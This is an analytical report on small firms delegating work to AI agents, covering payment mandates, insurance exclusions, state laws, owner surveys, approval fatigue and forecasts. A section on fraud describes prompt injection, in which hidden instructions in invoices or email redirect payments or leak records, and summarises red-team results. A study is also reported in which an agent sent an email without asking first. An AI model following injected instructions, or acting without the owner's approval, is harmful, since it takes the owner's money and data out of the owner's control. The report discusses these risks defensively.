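Payment companies are building records of what an agent's owner allowed it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates". An owner who won't be present at the purchase signs one in advance, setting out what the agent may buy and on what conditions. Another mandate records the exact goods and price, and a third shows the bank and card network that an agent took part. That same year, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, so that a bank can recognize the agent and apply the owner's limits.

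These designs supply evidence about a disputed charge, but who pays still depends on the rules for the card or account. If an agent buys a $900 pump under a mandate with a $500 limit, the record should help the owner dispute the charge. If it buys the wrong pump for $400, the same record shows that the owner authorized a purchase of that size, which could weaken his case. A mandate also can't show whether a bill is genuine. The owner who let the agent pay known suppliers up to $500 would have signed a mandate that allowed the false bill.

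### The new exclusions in general liability policies

Most small firms carry general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone, damages property or commits certain wrongs in its advertising. Until recently these policies had no terms specific to AI, and insurers covered any related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes all three kinds of cover for claims "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes only the advertising cover, and a third applies to finished products and completed jobs.

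Verisk's new general liability exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to cover nearly every agent built on a language model. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, quotes the definition as any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses".

Even without the exclusion, general liability insurance would not normally have covered either of the plumbing firm's two errors, because a low price and a lost payment are financial losses without injury or property damage. The exclusion would matter if a customer reported a smell of gas, the agent offered an appointment on Tuesday, and the house burned down on Monday. The firm would expect its general liability policy to pay, but the broadest exclusion could leave it with no cover for by far the largest claim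 it is ever likely to face.

Keeping a person in the process may not restore the cover. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing that staff reviewed and approved before it contributed to a structural failure. The insurer could still argue that the loss arose from generative AI. So a firm whose office manager approves every AI-written reply could lose the same cover as one whose agent sends replies without approval. The exclusion penalizes any use of AI, so it gives the owner no particular reason to stay at level 2.

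Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, found 4,078 state filing records for the exclusions by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. Almost all were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. A filing only gives an insurer permission to use a form, so one filing could affect thousands of customers or none. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats such records as if they were policies.

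Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that insurers hold generative AI exclusions in reserve and underwriters apply them case by case. It also reports that about 40% of the exclusions filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy runs out. State regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the generative AI exclusions. Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the insurers that filed, so the exclusions could spread quickly as policies come up for renewal.

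Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the AI exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but noted that an insurer with a broad exclusion could lose customers to one without it. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and would benefit from wide adoption, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

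### Cover for agents' errors

When insurers excluded hacking and data breaches from standard policies about twenty years ago, a separate market for cyber insurance grew quickly. A similar market for AI insurance has started, but it is tiny. Joerg Proeve, a former insurance executive, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial" in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

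The policy closest to the plumbing firm's needs comes from Cowbell, an American insurer of small and medium-sized businesses. Available from January 1, 2027, it covers money that a firm loses through "manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures" and can't recover, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The false bill looks like manipulation, so the policy might well cover it. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the company's examples, including an agent that misreads approval statuses and pays duplicate and cancelled orders without sign-off.

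In that example, the agent skipped a required approval. If the owner had removed the approval requirement, an ordinary duplicate payment would no longer be an unapproved action, and the firm might have to argue that some other control had failed. The wording of the full policy will matter most to firms at level 3 and above.

Other products cover different losses. The policy from HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, is designed to restore the coverage that the new exclusions remove, so it would suit the gas leak better than the false bill. Owners can get it only through HSB's partner insurers, and only once regulators approve it, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. Armilla's policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, cover claims over agents' incorrect decisions and failures to pass a problem to a person.

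| Insurance | Wrong price | Bill paid to a fraudster | Injury after bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability with the broadest exclusion | No | No | No, if the claim arises from generative AI |
| Cowbell | Cost of correcting the quote; lost income not listed | Yes, if manipulation caused the loss | Listed |
| HSB | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Armilla | Claims over an agent's wrong decisions | Not listed | Not listed, except as a possible agent mistake |
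| Testudo | Customers' losses from negligent misstatements | Not listed | Listed |

None of these sellers has published a price for a firm of this size, but we can roughly estimate a fair price from the figures for supplier bills in the previous section. Suppose an unchecked agent gets 0.5% of the 120 monthly bills wrong, and one error in ten costs $2,550 while the rest cost $50. With a $1,000 deductible, the insurer would expect to pay $93 a month. If it spends 60% of premiums on claims, it would charge $155 a month. Insurance would then cut the firm's average monthly gain from $420 to $358, still slightly more than the $324 it gains by checking every bill. Affordable insurance could therefore help a cautious owner remove an approval gate, but only once the agent rarely makes mistakes.

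Insurers can't yet do this calculation with real data. Claims are sparse, and Proeve quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that current AI tests "were not designed for underwriting". Cyber insurers can scan a customer's network from outside, but that doesn't show which payments an agent may make without approval. Cowbell plans to assess how a business monitors its agents, what authority they have and what controls apply. Proeve warns that cyber insurers relied for years on customers' answers to similar questions, and found that many who reported having a safeguard hadn't set it up properly.

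A small firm can also get insurance through its software supplier. AIUC, a startup that Fortune (2025) profiled, tests agents by trying to make them fail, then sells insurance that covers both suppliers and their customers, at lower prices for safer systems. These tests cost too much for a plumber, but a supplier with thousands of customers can afford them. If accounting software companies bought this cover and promised to refund agents' payment errors, owners wouldn't need to find or understand a specialist policy.

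### State laws that reach small firms

Several states have barred the defence that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, California has not allowed businesses that used AI to argue in court that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah doesn't let a business defend a breach of consumer protection rules by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

Other state laws require businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer is dealing with AI. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks. Maine requires disclosure if a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, and California has banned the deceptive use of bots to sell goods online since 2019. A plumbing firm could meet most of these duties with a one-sentence disclosure at the start of each conversation. Agents that screen job applicants raise harder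 questions, because laws against discrimination apply to hiring whether a person or a program does it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that six in ten small businesses worry that differing state privacy and AI laws will raise their litigation and compliance costs. The survey question grouped litigation with compliance and privacy with AI, and it didn't cover agents' errors. In the same survey, 84% planned to use more technology over the next two to three years, so the worry doesn't seem to be stopping many of them from adopting it.

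### Whether liability is the main obstacle

Some legal questions remain open, and uncertainty can deter an owner more than a known cost. Kern (2026) examines whether AI can make binding declarations for a business and concludes that the law on cross-border trade needs further harmonization. Courts haven't yet interpreted the new insurance exclusions in a leading case. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurance speeds up adoption by rewarding safer practices and making more firms willing to use a technology. On that view, the exclusions will slow adoption.

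The law is fairly clear on the plumbing firm's two errors, though. The firm probably has to honour the quote and probably can't get the $480 back. Employers are in a similar position when an employee misquotes a job or pays a false bill, and they still hire people. Many owners also outsource payroll even though they usually remain liable for the taxes, so liability alone doesn't stop them from delegating.

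Liability for an agent is more worrying than liability for an employee, especially where a single mistake could cost more than the firm has. A firm can buy well-established insurance against theft by its staff, and an employee who might lose her job has a reason to be careful. An owner also learns over the years which employee to trust with the bank account, whereas a software update can change an agent overnight.

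Survey evidence doesn't support treating liability as the main obstacle. In the OECD's survey of small firms, far fewer named regulation as a barrier to digital tools than named maintenance costs or lack of training time, though the survey predates most firms' experience with agents. AI use among American employers also rose by almost half in the year the insurance exclusions arrived, but this is a weak test because few owners may have noticed the exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to underwriters, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

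Liability probably affects which tasks owners delegate more than whether they delegate at all. A wrong appointment time costs little whoever pays for it, so owners could safely hand scheduling to better agents without any change in the law. With large payments or advice about gas leaks, even a very reliable agent leaves the firm exposed to a loss it couldn't survive. For those tasks, insurers may decide how much authority an agent gets. The presenters that Big “I” cites expect some future exclusions to restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can audit. If insurers also require a person to approve payments above a certain amount, many firms will keep that step long after their agents are reliable enough to work without it.

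## What owners are willing to let an agent do

In surveys, most people would let an agent do much of a task, but many want to give final approval before it sends a message or spends money. In practice, people can become less strict. Programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent are more likely to switch off approvals as they gain experience, and users approve 97% of the requests they do see. No study cited here has followed small-business owners this way, so it is uncertain whether an owner who starts out approving every bill would later let the agent pay bills without asking.

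### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks across nine areas of life, and each person rated one random task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

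People favoured handing over the whole task in 15% of the ratings and none of it in 16%. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lower for personal finance (2.07) and workplace tasks (1.96). Personal finance divided people more than most subjects, with 17% of ratings for handing over the whole task and 19% for none of it.

The paper distinguishes how much of a task the agent carries out from who has final authority. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which is level 2 on the delegation scale. Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy and conclude that people prefer it.

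The survey's counts support that conclusion only weakly. In 48% of the 2,156 usable written answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. The question was how the AI should do the task, so many people who want to approve its work may not have mentioned it. But none of the rating questions covered final authority, so the survey doesn't measure how many would insist on it. The tasks were also hypothetical, and 62% of the respondents already had a positive view of AI.

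### What owners say

Business owners have answered narrower questions, mostly from companies with something to sell. The payments news site PYMNTS and Velera, which supplies technology to credit unions, surveyed 2,474 small and mid-size businesses. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that 31% wanted AI from their bank or credit union to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay bills. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Practical AI Opportunity* (2026) calls this pattern a "trust ladder", in which interest falls as AI moves from giving guidance to acting on its own.

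The drop from 31% to 21% is fairly small, though. Even 21% is probably many times the share of small firms that let an agent pay bills today, so a lack of interested owners doesn't explain why that share is so low. Some of the 21% may have been thinking of a system that asks for approval before each payment.

*Small Businesses Are Using AI*, a report by Simply Business, which sells insurance, describes an online survey of 1,047 American owners in late 2025 and early 2026. The survey found that 62% used AI and 31% used it for financial management and bookkeeping, but only 10% were willing to let it handle their business insurance. That figure may be low partly because owners gain little by delegating a task that comes up about once a year. The survey also found that 86% thought it important to be able to reach a person when dealing with an AI service. They were answering as customers, but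 their own customers may well feel the same.

The web-hosting company Bluehost asked 350 owners which tasks they would give an agent first. Website updates, search optimization and marketing ranked highest, ahead of customer service and inventory. Bluehost says owners are more cautious about tasks where a mistake would reach a customer directly. That doesn't explain the low rank of inventory, and a bad advertisement reaches customers too. Owners may instead have picked the tasks that bring in business. Bluehost, which sells website and marketing tools, gives no percentages for the tasks and doesn't explain how it chose the owners.

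### Regret after one email

People's reactions to a working agent are better evidence than their answers about an imaginary one. In a Virginia Tech study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an open-source agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first.

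The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. One of those four was checking which version of an assignment to hand in for a grade. A mistake there could have done more harm than a clumsy email, but the student would still have handed in the file personally.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without confirmation, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the message. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret: people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked first. Quality may have played a part, though, because the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks. They also all did the tasks in the same order, and a version of the agent that showed drafts first might have caused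 no regret.

If owners react like these students, their willingness to delegate a task won't closely follow the cost of errors. In the earlier example, a wrong customer reply cost $20 and a wrong payment $300, so on cost alone the plumbing firm should stop checking replies before it stops checking payments. But the owner might be more comfortable letting the agent pay the electricity bill than answer customers, because a reply goes to someone the owner knows, under the firm's name, and can't be unsent.

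### Approvals become less careful with use

The students used the agent for less than an hour, too short a time to show whether the regret fades. The best evidence over a longer period comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to JC AI Wiki's summary of the same research.

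Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is roughly the move from level 2 to level 3.

Growing trust explains only part of the increase in unapproved sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reproduced by The Greek Courier, uses data on people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged roughly five a day, and people who were unhappy with the agent would have quit long before reaching that number. Anthropic adds that the product asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

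Owners who keep the approval step don't seem to use it very carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people appear to pay more attention to one large decision than to dozens of small ones. The plumbing firm's owner might therefore catch more errors by reviewing 20 unusual bills than by approving all 120.

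Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and secretly replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a business owner with her own money at risk would probably refuse more often.

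Even so, careless approval could eliminate the $216 a month that the plumbing firm in the earlier cost example gained by checking every bill. If the office manager clicked "approve" almost instantly and caught 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, the firm would lose about $22 a month.

Anthropic used these results to justify a new default. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have run without routine approvals, and the automated check decides which actions to block. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic benefits when its agents run for longer, and its data come from programming, where earlier versions of files are often easy to restore. But a similar default in accounting software could move many firms to level 3 even if their owners became no more trusting, as default settings already do in online advertising.

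### Distrust after a visible mistake

Experience with an agent includes seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would later perform, and choose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model perform, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

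The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference. An owner who can set a $500 limit for an agent or exclude one supplier has a similar kind of control.

Later work suggests this distrust is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks they see as subjective. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but less on an algorithm once they had seen it err. This effect was offset when people were shown that the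 algorithm could learn.

All of these experiments involved advice or forecasts, which a person could still ignore. If the findings also apply to agents, owners' willingness to delegate is closely linked to the agent's reliability. With an agent that pays 99% of bills correctly, only 3% of owners would see no errors in a three-month trial of 360 bills. At 99.9%, 70% would see none.

Owners' willingness to delegate probably isn't fixed, but it may have to grow separately for each function. An owner who has come to trust an agent with bookings may still be wary of letting it pay suppliers. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, while their general attitude to AI made no clear difference. Their experience with AI may not be why they wanted more, since people may have tried it first on the tasks they most wanted to give up.

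### How owners can limit an agent's authority

An owner can give an agent some powers and withhold others. *What is AI agent banking and which platforms support it today*, by Meow, a company that offers business banking, treats reading an account, drafting a payment, submitting it and approving it as four separate powers. The consultancy KPMG recommends giving each agent its own identity, distinct from the customer's, and limiting what it can do, with whom, how fast and for how much.

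| Control | Example at the plumbing firm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent pays from an account that the owner tops up with $5,000 a week | It loses the $5,000 |
| Spending caps | $500 per bill and $5,000 per week | It pays ten false bills of $500 |
| Fixed list of payees | Only the owner can add a supplier or change bank details | It pays a real supplier twice |
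| Approval gate | The owner approves any bill that doesn't match an order | The owner approves without reading |
| Log | The bank records every payment | The owner finds the error after the money has gone |
| Undo | Payments wait a day before they leave | Nobody notices in time |

These controls work only if the agent can't change them. Current products for small firms rely heavily on owner approval. In *Novo Banking Agent helps business banking*, Foroudian describes an agent that can prepare a dispute over a charge or suggest a schedule for automatic payments, but can't move money without the owner's approval. Owners also choose how much the agent can see. At the lowest setting it reads only Novo's help pages, and at the highest it has access to balances, invoices and cards.

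Aion, a finance platform whose agent launched in November, has a stricter rule. It moves money only after someone with approval rights signs in, and a "yes" typed into the chat doesn't count as approval, according to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026). This keeps the agent from treating a casual remark as permission. Sequence's *Approving agent-initiated transfers* describes a more convenient process, in which Sequence holds the transfer and sends the owner a secure link by text message and email. The agent can also show the link in the chat.

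Owners may want to go further, but their bank may not let them. Four of the largest American banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A plumbing firm that banks with one of them would need another route to reach level 3 for bills, such as a payment service that accepts agents. Until the banks change their rules, many owners' willingness to delegate payments will have little effect.

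### Fraud and hidden instructions

A long record of correct payments doesn't rule out fraud, because it mostly shows how an agent handles legitimate bills. An agent that reads email and invoices may also read instructions that strangers have written for it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker might tell the agent to send private records to an outsider or replace a supplier's bank details. A person might never see these instructions, and an agent that pays 99.9% of ordinary bills correctly could still follow them every time.

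Defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an automated check on. Attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, which OpenAI has since updated. The attackers developed their methods against an older Claude model, and a real criminal could tailor an attack to the current one.

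A perfect score on 72 scenarios also doesn't rule out rare failures. If 4% of such attacks succeeded, a test of 72 would still find no failures about one time in 20. Unlike ordinary mistakes, attacks can also be aimed at an agent's weak points and repeated until one works.

Small firms do take fraud seriously. In Payments Canada's *A spotlight on small business payments*, 44% of small and medium-sized firms said fraud detection was the use of generative AI that would benefit them most, and 37% wanted a service that checks a payee's name against the account before they pay. Such a check could catch a false bill in a real supplier's name.

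Limits that the agent can't change protect the firm even when an attacker fools the agent. If only the owner can edit the list of payees, and she phones a supplier before accepting new bank details, the agent can't send money to a new account without her approval. Even after a year without a mistake, she could sensibly keep this control while letting the agent pay the phone bill without asking.

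## What developers and forecasters predicted, and how they fared

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but predictions that agents would soon change how companies work have mostly come true late, in part or not at all. Businesses have forecast their own AI use six months ahead fairly accurately. Only one of the predictions below, from the research firm Gartner, estimates what share of decisions agents will make alone, and it covers work in general rather than small firms.

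### Agents in the workforce

In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits when companies expect a lot from them. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts A Major Shift* dropped Altman's hedge and reported that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025.

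AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known forecasts, marks this prediction as missed. That is fair for the part about output, but the rest arguably came true, because programmers started giving agents real work in 2025. Still, only about 1% of British businesses with at least five employees had agents early that year, and in the four-country survey of executives published a year later, nine in ten reported no effect on productivity.

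80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and follows AI forecasts, explains that the reasoning models of 2025 became much better at maths, logic and coding, where answers are easy to check, but didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event. Much of a small firm's office work is closer to those last two tasks.

### A billion-dollar company with one employee

In early 2024 Altman said that he and other technology executives were betting on what year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later predicted 2026, with 70% to 80% confidence according to the website *Meaning in the Age of AI*. In May 2026 he still thought it could happen that year, Eastern Eye reported. Both men's companies sell tools that such a founder would use.

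The best-known candidate is Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs run by Matthew Gallagher and his brother. In spring 2026 it was on track for $1.8 billion in sales for the year, and Altman told the New York Times that he had won the bet, according to Moneywise. Medvi doesn't strictly fit the prediction of a one-person company worth $1 billion, because it has two people and the $1.8 billion is its sales, not its value. But PYMNTS puts its profit margin at nearly three times the 5.5% of a large competitor. At that margin, Medvi would make almost $300 million in profit, and if that lasted, the company would be worth well over $1 billion.

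Medvi may not last. Buntz (2026) pointed out in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned the company before the Times profiled it. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* says the agency's letter raised the possibility of seizures or an injunction, and describes allegations of fake doctor profiles and fabricated before-and-after pictures.

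Even an undisputed success would be weak evidence about ordinary small businesses. It would be one company among about 6 million, designed around AI from the first day. If it had no paid staff, it wouldn't count as an employer firm.

### Every business, and 15% of decisions

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, which sells advertising and messaging services to businesses, predicted in 2024 that every business would eventually have an AI agent to deal with customers, much as it has a website and an email address. The prediction can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline. By this report's estimates, about 6% of small American employers now have an agent of any kind. Adoption by every business is also a lot to expect, since about a quarter of small American firms still had no computer in 1998.

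Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024, and a third of business software applications would include agents. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. Gartner sells advice on which technology to buy, so it has a reason to predict both great promise and frequent failure.

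Small firms look very unlikely to have agents making 15% of their decisions by 2028. The plumbing firm would reach that share if an agent paid its routine bills, which account for 100 of its 672 monthly actions. But only 2% of small firms have an agent at level 3 or above. If each of them delegated that much and were of average size, agents would take only 0.3% of all small firms' actions. That share would have to grow fiftyfold in about two years to reach 15%. Large companies could make up some of the difference.

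The figure also depends on what counts as an agent's decision. Google's software might make 5,000 bids a month for the plumbing firm, far more than its 672 other actions. Gartner evidently excludes such systems, since its count for 2024 is zero. But Gartner complains of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are real. If those labels become accepted, a later survey could find many more "agent decisions" at firms that have changed nothing.

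The cancellation forecast has another year to run. It could come true even if agents spread quickly, because companies that start 100 projects and cancel 40 still have 60 more than before. It also applies poorly to small firms, because a plumber who stops using the agent in his booking software hasn't cancelled a project, and no survey would record that he stopped.

Gartner's forecast about software looks the safest of the three because it depends on vendors choosing to add agents to their products, which Square, Intuit and others have already done. The forecast doesn't cover whether customers will let those agents act.

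### What Anthropic said in 2026

Anthropic's recent statements address delegation more directly. *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), an unofficial summary of a discussion the company published in May, includes the view that programmers' experience with AI previews what all knowledge workers will have in two to three years. If so, by 2028 or 2029 an office manager would let an agent run and step in when it goes wrong. However, programmers can test an agent's work automatically and restore an earlier version if it fails, advantages an office manager lacks.

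Supervising agents takes a lot of time even for people who use them heavily, and a 12-person firm has little attention to spare. In October, Fortune reported that Anthropic calls human attention the bottleneck.

Amodei is more cautious with his company's money. In February he explained why Anthropic wasn't buying even more computing power. He said that if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). So he treats a one-year error in predicting demand for AI as a real possibility, and an owner planning around his forecasts should allow for at least that much error.

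| Prediction | Made | What the forecaster sells | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | January 2025 | AI models and agents | Coding agents arrived; little measured effect on output |
| Amodei: a one-person billion-dollar company in 2026 | 2025, repeated in May 2026 | AI models and agents | The best-known candidate has two employees and legal trouble |
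| Zuckerberg: every business will have an agent | 2024 | Advertising and messaging | No deadline; about 6% of small US employers |
| Gartner: agents make at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028 | June 2025 | Research and advice | Not yet due; perhaps 0.3% in small US firms |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | June 2025 | Research and advice | Not yet due |
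| Anthropic: other knowledge workers follow programmers in two to three years | May 2026 | AI models and agents | Not yet due |

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Company leaders' predictions look more accurate when they are about what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

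Some forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

Some forecasts came much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score had been 2% until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. The worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd found that his predictions improved once he assumed the faster recent trend would continue.

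AI Forecast Ledger judges company leaders much more harshly. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it marked four as missed, including Altman's on agents and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The two scorings are compatible because the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions and gives no credit to one that comes true six months late. A six-month delay may not matter much to a small business deciding whether to replace its booking system this year, but it could ruin Anthropic's computing budget.

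### What a good record on capability says about delegation

Todd's scoring gives a reason not to predict delegation directly from AI capability. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were about right, even though they badly underestimated the technology. If economic effects closely followed capability, forecasters should have underestimated those too. Either the effects take longer to arrive than forecasters assumed, or they depend more on things other than capability.

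Most people on the panel that Todd joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so they clearly underestimated AI use, though the error was much smaller than the one for maths. These figures cover only assistance, and a person may still make every decision.

Revenue seems to be better evidence of adoption because customers have to pay, but small firms contribute so little of it that OpenAI and Anthropic could beat or miss revenue forecasts regardless of how much those firms delegate. If each of the roughly 6 million American employers with fewer than 100 people paid $28 a month, the median JPMorganChase found after two years among firms that started in 2024, the total would be $2 billion a year. That is 2% of the $100 billion a year that the two companies were earning in July.

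Developers have been better than outsiders at predicting how fast models improve, so their forecast that error rates will keep falling deserves some weight. Those rates matter here because they partly determine whether an owner gains by no longer checking an agent's work. But developers have not shown the same skill at predicting when customers will act on these improvements.

Todd's rule of thumb is that predictions take one to three times as long to come true as forecast. Applied to Anthropic's forecast about knowledge workers, it stretches two to three years from May 2026 to roughly two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. The rule comes mostly from short-range predictions about capability, so this range could easily be too narrow for a change that also depends on banks and insurers.

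### What businesses expected of themselves

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked employers whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and Allen reports that actual use was in line with that by the end of June.

In November 2025, the Bureau switched to a broader question, which raised the reported rate of AI use from about 10% to about 18%. The rate jumped 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. Comparing the 9% forecast from early 2025 with the 18% rate in December would therefore wrongly suggest that AI use had grown twice as fast as firms planned. Poleg's *Firms using AI* charts the two wordings as separate series to avoid such errors.

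On the broader question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share expected to use it within six months was 22%. On the same question, the rate was 19.8% on May 3, so a little less than half of the expected rise had happened. But the six months hadn't ended for any firm, because the first ones answered in mid-November. Willison's averages by firm size imply a national rate of about 23% for the 12 weeks to October 4, so firms reached 22% either on time or a couple of months late.

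By November, employers' use of AI had passed all of their recent forecasts. In Census Bureau surveys from December to early May, between 20% and 23% of employers expected to be using AI six months later. The last of those six-month periods ended at the beginning of November, when 25.0% were using it.

A rise from 18% to 22% in six months is a logistic growth rate of 0.50 a year, almost the same as the 0.52 among small firms in OECD countries. Businesses were in effect predicting that the recent trend would continue, the same approach that worked for Todd.

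AI use also rose among small firms, but less steadily. Between December and May, it rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in the spring, but an average of 23.3% did over the 12 weeks to October 4, so their use had not peaked by May.

A correct total can also hide many individual mistakes. If five firms in every hundred planned to start using AI and didn't, while five others started without having planned to, the total would still match the forecast. These results still suggest that the Bureau could learn something by asking owners whether they expect to let software send messages or pay bills without approval in the next six months. Their answers would probably be less accurate than those about AI use. An owner can buy a chatbot for $20 whenever she likes, but her decision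 to stop approving payments may depend on software mistakes she hasn't seen yet.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. A better model has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. The later steps depend on how fast people and institutions adapt, however quickly the models improve.

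Rapid progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never argued that models would stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned readers who had warmed to the idea because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood it. Todd's finding that the economy has changed little despite astonishing results in maths is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

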